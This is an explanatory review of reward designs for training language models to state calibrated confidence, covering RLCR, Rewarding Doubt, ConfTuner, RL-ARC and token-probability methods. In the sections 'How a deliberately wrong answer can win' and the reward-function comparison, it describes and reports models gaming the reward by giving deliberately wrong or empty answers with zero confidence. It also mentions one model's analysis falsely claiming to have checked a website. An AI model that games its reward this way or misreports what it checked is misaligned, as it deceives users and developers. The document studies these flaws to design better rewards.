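One test question was who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The correct answer is Annick Bricaud. The model trained with RLVR answered Laurence C. Smith and gave its confidence as 100. The model trained with RLCR answered "Dr. David W. Schiedek", wrote in its analysis that the name isn't well known in oceanography, and gave a confidence of 0.25. Both answers are wrong, but the RLCR formula would give the first a reward of −1 and the second a reward of −0.06.

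The analysis in this example also includes the claim that the society's website has no information about the winner, although the model never accessed the website. This doesn't directly affect the reward, which depends only on the answer and the number. The analysis can improve the reward only by leading to a better number.

### Why the likeliest answer earns the most

The table shows that a wrong answer never earns more than a correct one, as Damani and colleagues point out. But the model doesn't know for certain which kind of answer it is giving, so what matters is the expected reward. The first section showed that the expected Brier penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Subtracting this from the expected correctness reward p gives

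p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero if the model reports q = p and lowers the expected reward otherwise, so reporting p is optimal for any given answer. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. If it gives one candidate answer a 60 percent chance of being correct and another 30 percent, the first has an expected reward of 0.36 and the second 0.09.

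However, the curve p² is nearly flat near zero. Raising the chance of success from 5 to 10 percent adds only 0.0075 to the expected reward, while raising it from 85 to 90 percent adds 0.0875. Under RLVR, either change adds 0.05. The combined reward therefore gives a weaker incentive than RLVR to improve on questions the model nearly always gets wrong, and a stronger one on questions it nearly always gets right.

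### How a deliberately wrong answer can win

If a developer drops the correctness term and rewards the Brier score alone, a model whose stated confidence equals its probability p of being correct receives −p(1 − p) on average, which is zero when p is 0 or 1. A model that writes nonsense and states a confidence of 0 therefore receives the same reward as it would for a correct answer it was certain of, and more than it would for a sincere answer it was unsure of. The nonsense answer is perfectly calibrated because the stated confidence matches its zero chance of being correct.

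The exploit can return even with the correctness term in place. If the Brier penalty counts double, an honest model earns

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. A sincere answer with a 40 percent chance of being correct has an expected reward of −0.08, so the deliberately wrong answer, at 0, is better.

The logarithmic score causes the same problem when it has the same weight as the correctness reward. With natural logarithms, an honest model earns p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) on average. At p = 0.5 this is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while an answer the model knows is wrong, given with a confidence of 0, again earns 0. A sincere answer is the better choice only when its chance of being correct is above about 65 percent.

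The expected rewards of an honest model under all four formulas are as follows:

| Chance of being correct | Correctness + Brier | Brier alone | Correctness + 2 × Brier | Correctness + logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.19 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

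Damani and colleagues took a model that RLVR had already made accurate and trained it further on the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero because it gave empty or trivial answers. It gave them with a confidence of 0, so its calibration error was also zero.

In a toy task, the model sees up to five draws from a lottery with five possible outcomes and unknown odds, and has to predict the next draw. The prompt also allows it to answer "−1", which is always wrong, with a confidence of 0. With the logarithmic score added to the correctness reward, the model soon gave this answer almost every time. With the Brier score, it made real predictions, got 34.4 percent of them right, and had an ECE of 0.02.

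The exploit is easy to find in the toy task because the prompt describes it. When Damani and colleagues used the logarithmic version on ordinary factual questions, the model didn't collapse. It did slightly worse than with the Brier score, with 59.5 percent accuracy instead of 62.1 and an ECE of 0.07 instead of 0.03. They suggest that the collapse depends on the data and the size of the model. It may also matter that a model trained to answer questions rarely gives a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, so training has few chances to reinforce that behavior.

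### The theorem and its conditions

Damani and colleagues prove a general result about rewards of the form

R = λc − S(q, c)

where λ is the reward for being correct and S is a penalty that depends on the stated confidence and the outcome. First, honest confidence is the best report for every answer exactly when S is proper. Second, for a model that reports honestly, a likelier answer never earns less than an unlikelier one exactly when

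S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p between 0 and 1

The left side of this condition is the penalty for a correct answer minus the penalty for a wrong answer, both at confidence p. It is positive when confidence is low, because low confidence is a worse prediction for a correct answer than for a wrong one. A model with very low confidence can therefore reduce its penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, and λ has to be large enough to outweigh that reduction.

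The proof differentiates an honest model's expected reward with respect to p. A small increase in p makes the model slightly more likely to be correct and also changes its report. The change in the report has no first-order effect, because the honest report already maximizes expected reward. The slope is therefore λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)], so expected reward never falls as p rises, as long as the bracketed difference never exceeds λ.

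For the Brier score, the bracket is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p. Its largest value is 1, at p = 0, so λ = 1 is just enough. RLCR's equal weighting is therefore the heaviest Brier penalty the theorem allows. With a heavier penalty, a deliberately wrong answer would have a higher expected reward than a real attempt when the chance of being correct is low enough. A developer who wanted some margin could halve the penalty. Reporting honest confidence would still be optimal, and an honest model's expected reward would be (p + p²)/2, which increases with p at a meaningful rate even near p = 0.

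Damani and colleagues state the condition correctly in their proof, with "at most", but in the main text they write "less than", which would exclude their own reward. The guarantee holds for a bounded proper scoring rule only if λ is large enough for that rule, although they say on their project page that it holds for any such rule. For example, twice the Brier score is still bounded, but the guarantee fails for it at λ = 1.

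For the logarithmic score, the bracket is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite λ satisfies the condition for every p. A large λ still shrinks the problem. With λ = 5, the deliberately wrong answer beats only answers with less than about a 2 percent chance of being correct.

The second half of the theorem assumes that the model already reports its confidence honestly, which isn't true at the start of training. By the formula p² − (q − p)², a sincere answer earns more than a deliberately wrong one only if q is less than 2p. On one of the test sets, the untrained model was right about 40 percent of the time and, judging by its ECE, stated an average confidence of about 93 percent. It would therefore have earned more by giving deliberately wrong answers. Lowering its confidence would have earned even more, and the model learned to do this.

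The theorem also applies to the reward before GRPO rescales it. Damani and colleagues subtract the group's mean reward but don't divide by its standard deviation. They did this to help the model learn from badly miscalibrated examples, and it also removes a step that can make a proper score improper.

### Results on trained and held-out questions

The main experiments use Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. One version trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require information from two paragraphs. Damani and colleagues removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. Another version trained on 15,000 maths problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost without error.

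The baselines for RLCR were the untrained base model, RLVR, and RLVR combined with a classifier. The classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model that reads the RLVR model's solution and predicts whether it is correct. The combination is a strong baseline, but it requires users to run two large models. "Held-out" in the table means the average over datasets from outside the training domain, six for the HotpotQA models and five for the maths models.

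| Trained on | Model | Accuracy, same domain | ECE, same domain | Accuracy, held-out | ECE, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Base (untrained) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR + classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths | Base (untrained) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
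| Maths | RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths | RLVR + classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| Maths | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR produces much lower calibration error than RLVR, with a 92 percent reduction on HotpotQA. Accuracy in the training domain falls only slightly. Damani and colleagues claim "no loss in accuracy" in their conference abstract, which is a little too strong, but the drop of 0.9 points on HotpotQA is well within the margin of error of about 3 points. The HotpotQA model's higher held-out accuracy comes almost entirely from two maths tests, so it is weak evidence of a general benefit.

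The comparison with the classifier is closer. On maths, the two have the same ECE, and the classifier is better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR does better on held-out questions, but a classifier trained with squared error instead of the logarithmic score reached 0.27 on the maths side, within 0.02 of RLCR. RLCR's clearest benefit there is that it needs only one model.

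Isha Puri, the paper's other lead author, tells MIT EECS that ordinary reinforcement learning "actively hurts" calibration. The table supports this only for held-out questions. On the trained ones, RLVR lowered ECE because accuracy rose closer to the model's confidence. But the confidence scores of the HotpotQA version of the RLVR model had an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the model was right 12 percent of the time and had an ECE of 0.88, so it must have claimed near certainty on almost every question.

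Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA experiment with two other models. With OLMo-2-7B, RLCR had an ECE of 0.09 and RLVR 0.38. The gain was smaller with Qwen3-8B, where RLCR had an ECE of 0.23 and RLVR 0.36. RLCR's accuracy was within a point of RLVR's with both models.

### The reward and the written analysis

RLCR changes the prompt as well as the reward. The RLVR model never had to state a confidence during training. At test time, Damani and colleagues appended an unfinished sentence about its confidence, and the model filled in the number. Some of the difference between the two models could come from RLCR's prompt to think about uncertainty, so they tested the two changes separately on HotpotQA.

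Asking the RLVR model to analyze its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below both of the RLVR model's scores. So most of the improvement comes from training on the reward. Skipping the analysis also shortened the average response from 249 tokens (word pieces) to 113, so a developer who wants faster responses could leave it out and keep most of the benefit.

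The analysis in RLCR outputs contains some information about whether an answer is correct. Damani and colleagues trained classifiers of three sizes to predict correctness, some from RLVR outputs and some from RLCR outputs with the confidence figure removed. The smaller classifiers did better with the RLCR outputs, while the 7-billion-parameter one did about equally well with either, apparently because a large classifier can detect the weak points in a solution even when the text doesn't spell them out.

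On maths, the analyses were often generic. To improve them, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, write analyses of 500 solutions, and fine-tuned the model on these before reinforcement learning. ECE improved to 0.08 on maths and 0.18 on held-out questions, but held-out accuracy fell from 50.9 to 43.8 percent. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field, even when the question had nothing to do with maths. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against this raised accuracy to 49.8 percent, so the fall was evidently partly a formatting problem.

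### The cost in accuracy on harder problems

Two other groups have rerun RLCR as a baseline for their own methods, and both found a larger drop in accuracy. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B three times with each method. RLCR's accuracy was 68.2 percent on maths and 55.3 percent on programming, compared with 70.6 and 58.1 percent for the plain correctness reward. RLCR's ECE was lower on both, at 0.16 compared with 0.20 on maths and 0.08 compared with 0.18 on programming.

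In the rerun by Ma and colleagues, RLCR averaged 56.5 percent accuracy across five maths tests. The model trained only for correctness averaged 60.4 percent when it just answered and 57.4 percent when it also had to state its confidence, so the request for a confidence statement accounts for most of the difference. RLCR was more accurate than the model that stated its confidence on three tests and less accurate on the two hardest, which come from the American maths competition AIME. On the 2024 AIME problems, RLCR's accuracy was 32.8 percent, compared with 40.0 percent for that model, but its ECE was much lower, at 0.22 compared with 0.52.

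Given the flat part of the p² curve, one would expect a loss on the hardest problems. At a stated confidence of q, a correct answer receives 2q more reward than a wrong one. If a model honestly states 5 percent confidence, a success therefore receives only 0.1 more than a failure, compared with 1 more under RLVR. This leaves little extra reward for the rare successes from which the model could learn the most. Dividing by the standard deviation of rewards within each group of sampled answers, as both papers do in their descriptions of GRPO, would restore some of that difference. But nobody has tested this explanation directly, and each year's AIME has only 30 problems.

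Ma and colleagues offer a different explanation, arguing that for an overconfident model, the direction of training that raises accuracy fastest also raises confidence, and so conflicts with the direction that reduces calibration error. But their proof derives the second direction with accuracy held fixed, even though changes in accuracy also affect calibration error. If accuracy rises by more than average confidence, an overconfident model becomes better calibrated. In their idealised setting, confidence lies between 0 and 1 and can't rise faster than accuracy along the direction that raises accuracy fastest. If calibration error is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, the conflict therefore disappears once the calculation includes changes in both.

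Their remedy may be sound even if the proof isn't. They give the reasoning and the confidence statement separate rewards, and each reward affects only its own part of the text. A correct answer then earns the full reward of 1, whatever confidence the model states. In their tests this kept accuracy at 60.8 percent, with an average ECE of 0.13, slightly below RLCR's 0.14. Fan and colleagues also reran this method on maths, where it was again more accurate than RLCR, at 72.2 percent, but had a higher ECE, at 0.22 against 0.16.

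Both designs have a problem because the model writes its confidence as text. Suppose that for the same answer it writes 0.6 half the time and 0.8 the other half. Fan and colleagues show that the expected Brier penalty is then higher than if it always wrote 0.7, by the variance of the reported confidence, here 0.01. Training therefore favours a fixed number in each situation. The model can still use different numbers in different situations, but in Fan and colleagues' runs the numbers clustered. The RLCR model's confidence gave users only 15 possible cut-off points on maths and 12 on programming. In the original HotpotQA experiment the stated confidences covered the whole range, so the clustering may depend on the model or the task.

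### Using the confidence to choose among answers

If a model can state how likely it is to be right, users can sample several answers and use the stated confidences to help choose between them. Majority voting picks the most frequent answer, whereas confidence-weighted voting adds up the confidences stated for each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Suppose three samples give the answer 12 with a confidence of 0.3 each, and two give 15 with a confidence of 0.7 each. Majority voting picks 12, but confidence-weighted voting picks 15, by 1.4 to 0.9.

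Damani and colleagues tested voting weighted by stated confidence, using the HotpotQA version of RLCR on seven datasets. On average, the weighted vote was more accurate than both an ordinary majority vote and picking the single most confident answer. It also beat two methods that used the probability of the generated text in place of the stated confidence. In another test, they kept the answer fixed, sampled several analyses of it, and averaged the resulting confidences. This improved the Brier score only modestly, because the model usually gave similar confidences each time.

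Sampling several answers to a question can also reveal contradictions. If only one answer can be correct, a model's confidences in different answers shouldn't add up to more than 1. RLCR's totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded 1 on unfamiliar datasets, though by less than RLVR's. Damani and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with calibration error on held-out data that is often high in absolute terms. RLCR can also be underconfident. On a test of common sense, the version trained on HotpotQA got 91 percent of the answers right but had an ECE of 0.30, which at that accuracy must come mostly from stating too little confidence.

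## Rewarding confidence with the logarithmic score

RLCR trains a model's answer and its stated confidence together, and replacing its Brier term with a logarithmic one created an incentive for wrong answers. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by training only the confidence. Its reward is the logarithmic score alone, with no separate term for correctness.

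### Confidence as a bet

Bani-Harouni and colleagues compare stating a confidence to placing a bet, where higher confidence means a larger stake. The model answers a question and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. Dividing the rating by ten gives q, and the reward is

R = ln q if the answer is correct, and ln(1 − q) if it is wrong

Raising the rating from 6 to 9 adds 0.41 to the reward if the answer is right and subtracts 1.39 if it is wrong. The higher rating therefore gives a higher expected reward only when the answer has more than a 77 percent chance of being right.

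| Confidence stated for a wrong answer | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |

When an answer is wrong, raising its stated confidence from 90 to 99 percent adds only 0.17 to the Brier penalty but doubles the logarithmic one. Under the Brier score, a model that overstates its chance of being correct by nine points loses 0.008 on average, whether it says 59 percent instead of 50 or 99 percent instead of 90. Under the logarithmic score, it loses 0.016 on average at 59 percent and 0.144 at 99 percent. The logarithmic score therefore suits uses in which people stop checking answers above a very high confidence.

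A wrong answer at full confidence would receive an infinite penalty, which no training algorithm can use. Bani-Harouni and colleagues therefore clip q to between 0.001 and 0.999, so that a wrong answer rated 10 receives a penalty of 6.9. The formula in their appendix still gives an infinite penalty here, apparently by mistake, since their text describes the clipping correctly. With whole-number ratings, the clip changes only the rewards for 0 and 10. The penalty for a wrong answer rated 9 is just 2.3, so 10 is a better rating than 9 only when the chance of being right is above about 98 percent. Under the Brier score, that threshold would be 95 percent.

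The last step rescales the rewards to run from −1 to 1. The same rescaling applies to every answer, so it doesn't change which confidence rating is best. GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation can change it. A response in the wrong format gets −3, which is lower than the reward for a wrong answer given with the highest confidence.

### Why the exploit disappears

During training, the model first generates an answer. The trainer adds this answer to the prompt, and the model generates its rating in a separate step. The training algorithm, PPO, optimizes only the rating.

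Suppose the model's answer has a 30 percent chance of being right. The answer is already fixed when the model chooses its rating, so its best rating is 3. If the reward also trained the answer, the model could learn to replace it with one that is certain to be wrong and rate that 0.

Clipping the reward wouldn't by itself remove the incentive to answer wrongly. If the clipped reward were also used to train the answer, a developer would have to add a correctness reward of at least 6.9 to remove that incentive, according to the condition that Damani and colleagues proved for RLCR.

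A drawback of holding the answer fixed is that the model isn't trained to answer correctly. Training can still change the answers by accident, because the same parameters produce both the answer and the rating. In the main experiment, accuracy was 63.1 percent both before and after training. With four other models, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 1.4.

### Results on trivia and medical questions

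The main experiment trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. An answer counted as correct if it shared enough words with a reference answer. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) and the area under the curve (AUC).

| Method | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, asked for a rating | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Probability of the answer's text | 0.32 | 0.78 |
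| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| PPO-M | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| PPO-C | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Trained probe | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.02 | 0.86 |

PPO-M and PPO-C, the repairs to preference training by Leng and colleagues, did about as badly as the untrained model. The best competitor was the probe, a small separate network that reads the model's internal activations and learns from the same right-or-wrong labels. It matched Rewarding Doubt on calibration but was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. With the four other models, the probe had the lower ECE on all four, and Rewarding Doubt had the higher AUC on three. The comparison is a little uneven because the probe's prompt asked only for an answer, and most of the models got fewer questions right with it. For Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was 25 percent with that prompt and 42 percent with Rewarding Doubt's.

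Rewarding Doubt did better than the probe on unfamiliar questions. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the model trained on trivia had an ECE of 0.11, compared with 0.45 before training and 0.21 for the probe. On CommonsenseQA, its ECE stayed at about 0.29, but its AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues also trained a model on questions with several correct answers, where it rated each answer separately. ECE fell from 0.53 to either 0.08 or 0.11; the paper gives both figures for what appears to be the same model. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, and each training run took seven days on one graphics processor.

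### A comparison of reward functions

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when such scores train the answer too. They trained two small Qwen models with Dr GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For Google's Gemma 4 E2B, they needed a more stable variant, DAPO, which they also ran without the division.

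The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B with eight of the rewards. The HotpotQA questions come with two source texts removed at random, so some are hard to answer. DeepMath is a set of difficult maths problems.

| Reward | If right | If wrong | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Logarithmic only | ln q | ln(1 − q) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
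| Brier only | −(1 − q)² | −q² | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + logarithmic | 1 + ln q | ln(1 − q) | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 1 − 2(1 − q)² | −2q² | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + 0.19 × logarithmic | 1 + 0.19 ln q | 0.19 ln(1 − q) | 62.7% | 20.9% | 53.3% |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 1 − (1 − q)² | −q² | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Brier-log hybrid | q | q + ln(1 − q) | 61.1% | 19.2% | 33.1% |

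Training with the logarithmic score alone left accuracy unchanged in Rewarding Doubt but destroyed accuracy here. The difference is consistent with the idea that accuracy suffers when the score is used to train the answer.

The results also show that models can find the exploit on ordinary questions without a prompt that describes it. When they did, they often wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On HotpotQA, the losses fit the theory from the previous section. The logarithmic term, which makes deliberately wrong answers advantageous on a wider range of questions, reduced accuracy more than the doubled Brier term did. Under both terms, accuracy fell proportionally more on hard questions than on easy ones. A developer watching only average accuracy could miss a model that gives up on hard questions while improving on the rest.

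The exploit didn't appear when the logarithmic term had a weight of 0.19. The trainer kept the confidence used in the reward above roughly half a percent, and according to the theory, a correctness reward of 1 outweighs the smaller logarithmic term over that range.

Tan and colleagues also extend the theorem of Damani and colleagues to rewards in which the bonus for being right varies with confidence. If the score is proper, a model never gains by answering wrongly on purpose if, at the lowest confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. The hybrid in the table meets this condition even though its penalty for a confident error is unlimited. The logarithmic score does not, because its penalty for a right answer given with almost no confidence is also unlimited.

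The hybrid reward was safe from the exploit but didn't work well everywhere. Tan and colleagues describe accuracy under the safe rewards as largely similar to accuracy after training on correctness alone, but on the easy DeepMath problems the hybrid reached only 33 percent, compared with 53 percent for correctness alone. One possible reason is that a model that honestly reports a small chance p of being right receives an average reward of only about p²/2 under the hybrid, half of what it receives under RLCR, so it has even less incentive to improve on problems it rarely solves.

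### Predicting which way a model will err

A proper score makes the honest report best, but a model that can't judge its chances exactly will miss it, and scores differ in how much they charge for missing on either side. Tan and colleagues' analysis gives the slope of the expected reward as

slope = −w(q) × (q − p)

where w(q) measures how strongly the score pushes the stated confidence toward the true chance. For the Brier score, w is 2 everywhere, so overstating and understating by the same amount cost the same. For the hybrid, w is 1/(1 − q), which grows as q approaches 1. Overstating therefore costs more, and a model that is unsure of its chances does better to err on the low side.

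They used this to design one family of rewards that should push models toward overconfidence and another that should push them toward underconfidence. They predicted that rewarding only correctness would produce the most overconfidence, followed in order by the first family, RLCR, the second family and the hybrid. To test this, they compared each model's average confidence with its accuracy.

The direction of the errors mostly matched the theory's prediction across the models and datasets, except for Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, which the researchers attribute to badly formatted outputs. However, the theory doesn't rank the rewards by overall quality. On BigMath, another set of maths problems, both RLCR's reward and the hybrid left Qwen2.5-3B well calibrated, so a developer who isn't especially worried about confident errors has little reason to prefer the hybrid.

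### Adding confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, return to the Brier score and ask the model for a second number, its confidence that its reasoning is sound. Writing v for this number, the reward is

R = 1 − (1 − q)² − 0.4(q − v)² if the answer is correct

R = −q² − 0.15v² if it is wrong

The first two terms for a correct answer and the first term for a wrong one are the RLCR reward. The new terms penalize a gap between the two confidences when the answer is right, and confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. They are meant to make the model consider flaws it noticed in its reasoning when it rates the answer. The reward checks whether the final answer is right but doesn't check the reasoning.

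The new terms make the score slightly improper. If an answer has a 50 percent chance of being right, the best report is q = 0.47 and v = 0.34. This matters little in practice, because the best q is never more than three percentage points below the true probability. With the best report, a sincere answer earns p × q on average and a known wrong answer earns zero, so deliberately answering wrong still lowers the expected reward.

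The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on maths. "Other subjects" averages six tests of general reasoning and factual knowledge.

| Training | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | Accuracy, other subjects | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |

RL-ARC recovers most of the accuracy that RLCR loses and is somewhat better calibrated. The same pattern held for a Llama model, but the accuracy gains were smaller for Qwen3-8B. On other subjects, the AUC for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.54 with both RLCR and RL-ARC, so the model's confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right under either method.

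As a control, Lee and Lee also shuffled RL-ARC's confidence figures at random among its answers. On other subjects, ECE rose only from 0.16 to 0.19, still slightly below RLCR's 0.20. They reasonably take the increase as evidence that the gain doesn't come only from a flatter spread of confidence. But most of RL-ARC's improvement over RLVR remained after the shuffling, so most of it came from stating less confidence overall.

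It is also unclear why the second number helps. When Lee and Lee kept only the penalty for wrong answers, ECE on other subjects was 0.15, the lowest of their variants. But under that reward the model can always write v = 0 without lowering its reward, and the best value of q is the same as in RLCR. The improvement must therefore come from how training proceeds, perhaps because pushing one number down also lowers the other, or from chance. ECE on other subjects ranged from 0.16 to 0.20 across the six weightings they tried, so the benefit depends on the weighting.

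### Calibration by ordinary gradient descent

ConfTuner, the method of Li and colleagues, raises the question of whether calibration needs reinforcement learning at all. The model answers a question, a check marks the answer right or wrong, and the trainer reads off the probability the model gives to each possible confidence figure from 0 to 100 percent. If πᵢ is the probability of writing "i percent" and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, training raises

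−Σ πᵢ (c − i/100)²

This *tokenized Brier score* is the average Brier reward the model would get if it wrote its confidence many times for the same answer. Suppose an answer is right and the model is equally likely to write 60 or 80 percent. Reinforcement learning would sample one of these figures and give a reward of −0.16 for 60 percent or −0.04 for 80 percent. ConfTuner uses the average, −0.10. Ordinary gradient descent can improve this average directly because its formula contains the model's probability of writing each figure.

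For a fixed answer, both methods therefore have the same goal, but ConfTuner avoids the noise that comes from sampling the confidence figure. Li and colleagues prove that the best policy puts all its probability on the figure closest to the true chance that the answer is correct, such as 67 percent for a chance of 0.667.

Training took only four minutes on four graphics processors, using 2,000 HotpotQA questions and one sampled answer per question. The table compares three models before and after training, with averages over HotpotQA and four datasets not used in training.

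| Model | ECE, HotpotQA | Average ECE | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.28 → 0.11 | 0.59 → 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.38 → 0.29 | 0.62 → 0.69 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.44 → 0.19 | 0.52 → 0.68 |

The method worked much less well on Qwen, which remained badly calibrated even on the kind of question it was trained on. Accuracy also fell in some cases. Llama's dropped from 36.2 to 33.2 percent on HotpotQA and from 71.1 to 66.8 percent on StrategyQA, a test of multi-step reasoning. The tokenized score doesn't train the answers, so these losses are probably side effects of changing shared parameters. Li and colleagues also added a term to Llama's training to keep its outputs close to the original ones, because otherwise it sometimes left out the confidence or repeated itself.

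Neither paper compares ConfTuner with Rewarding Doubt. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, ConfTuner's ECE was 0.04 and Rewarding Doubt's was 0.03, but their AUCs differed more, at 0.68 and 0.88. The comparison isn't fair, because Rewarding Doubt was trained on TriviaQA itself and the two groups used different prompts and checks. Still, Rewarding Doubt's longer training may have made the model better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

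A simple classifier came close to ConfTuner. Li and colleagues trained a single layer on top of an unchanged Llama model, initializing it from the model's output layer. It reached an average ECE of 0.13 and an AUC of 0.66. This option suits developers who can't risk any change in the answers. The advantage of fine-tuning is that the model includes its confidence in what it writes. After training on percentages, ConfTuner could also express its confidence in phrases such as "I'm fairly certain", and when GPT-4o converted these to percentages, the average ECE was 0.15.

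The model was also better calibrated when it stated its confidence after answering. Its average ECE was 0.11, compared with 0.18 when it had to state its confidence first, so writing the answer seems to give the model information about how likely it is to be right.

ConfTuner's shortcut works because the trainer can list every possible confidence figure and add up the results. There are too many possible chains of reasoning or written analyses to list, so a developer who wants the reward to improve those has to sample them, as RLCR does. Reinforcement learning is therefore worth the extra computation when the model also has to learn to solve the problems, but it is hard to justify when the model only has to state its confidence in answers it can already give.

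## Scoring the probabilities a model gives to its options

When a model chooses from a fixed list of options, a developer can measure its confidence in option "B" by reading the probability it gives to "B" as the next token. The model doesn't need to write any extra text, which matters when a developer has to screen millions of messages. But the probability means something different once the model has reasoned its way to an answer, and it is harder to use when answers are free text or when several are right.

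### Reading confidence from one token

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) studies the *decision token*, the token with which a model chooses an option. In a multiple-choice test it is a letter, and in a content filter it is "Safe" or "Unsafe". If the options are longer, the developer labels them A, B, C and so on, so that one token is enough. The model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the decision token, given the question and any reasoning it has already written.

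A model's measured confidence depends on whether tokens that aren't answer options are counted. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to "A", 0.2 to "B" and the remaining 0.2 to other tokens, such as a space or the first word of a sentence. Its raw confidence in A is 0.6, but among the options alone it is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) uses both versions and points out that neither, when read at the first token, measures confidence in an answer that comes after a chain of reasoning.

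Nobody has settled whether these probabilities are better than written confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier studies that reached opposite conclusions, and finds that the better method can change with the measure used, even for the same answers.

### Why a correctness reward pushes the probability toward 1

*SanSi* (2026), which describes a model built for typed decisions, says that a 0-or-1 reward like RLVR's "trains the answer, not the probability". Suppose a model gives options A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and these match how often each option is right on questions of this kind. Choosing A then gets an average reward of 0.6, B gets 0.3 and C gets 0.1. The average over the model's own choices is 0.46. Training makes options with above-average rewards more likely, so A's probability rises and those of B and C fall, although all three were already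 accurate. The expected reward is highest when A has a probability of 1.

One repair is to subtract the option's probability from the reward. If the model chooses option a, to which it gave probability qₐ, the reward is

r = cₐ − qₐ

where cₐ is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the example, A now earns 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 on average, and B and C also earn zero. No option does better than another, so training leaves the probabilities alone. If the model had given A a probability of 0.9, choosing A would earn −0.3 on average and training would push the figure down.

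This reward is a disguised Brier score. Averaged over the options the model might choose, the update is

Σ qₐ(cₐ − qₐ) ∇log qₐ = Σ (cₐ − qₐ) ∇qₐ = −½ ∇ Σ (qₐ − cₐ)²

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, the direction of change that raises a quantity fastest. The first step uses q∇log q = ∇q. The last expression is half the gradient of the negated Brier score, summed over all options.

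*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives the same identity and concludes that a developer who knows the right option can compute the Brier score for the whole list directly, reaching the same optimum without the noise of sampling one option at a time. *SanSi* compared this reward with a supervised loss in three runs and found little difference. Accuracy averaged 71.7 percent with the reward and 72.0 percent with the supervised loss, while the expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.08 and 0.09, respectively.

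### Decisions after a chain of reasoning

Yaldiz and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on commonsense multiple choice and content moderation. For multiple choice, they used 500 training questions from CommonsenseQA and also tested the models on OpenBookQA. For moderation, they used 500 training messages from a dataset that OpenAI released and also tested the models on XSTest, which checks for exaggerated caution.

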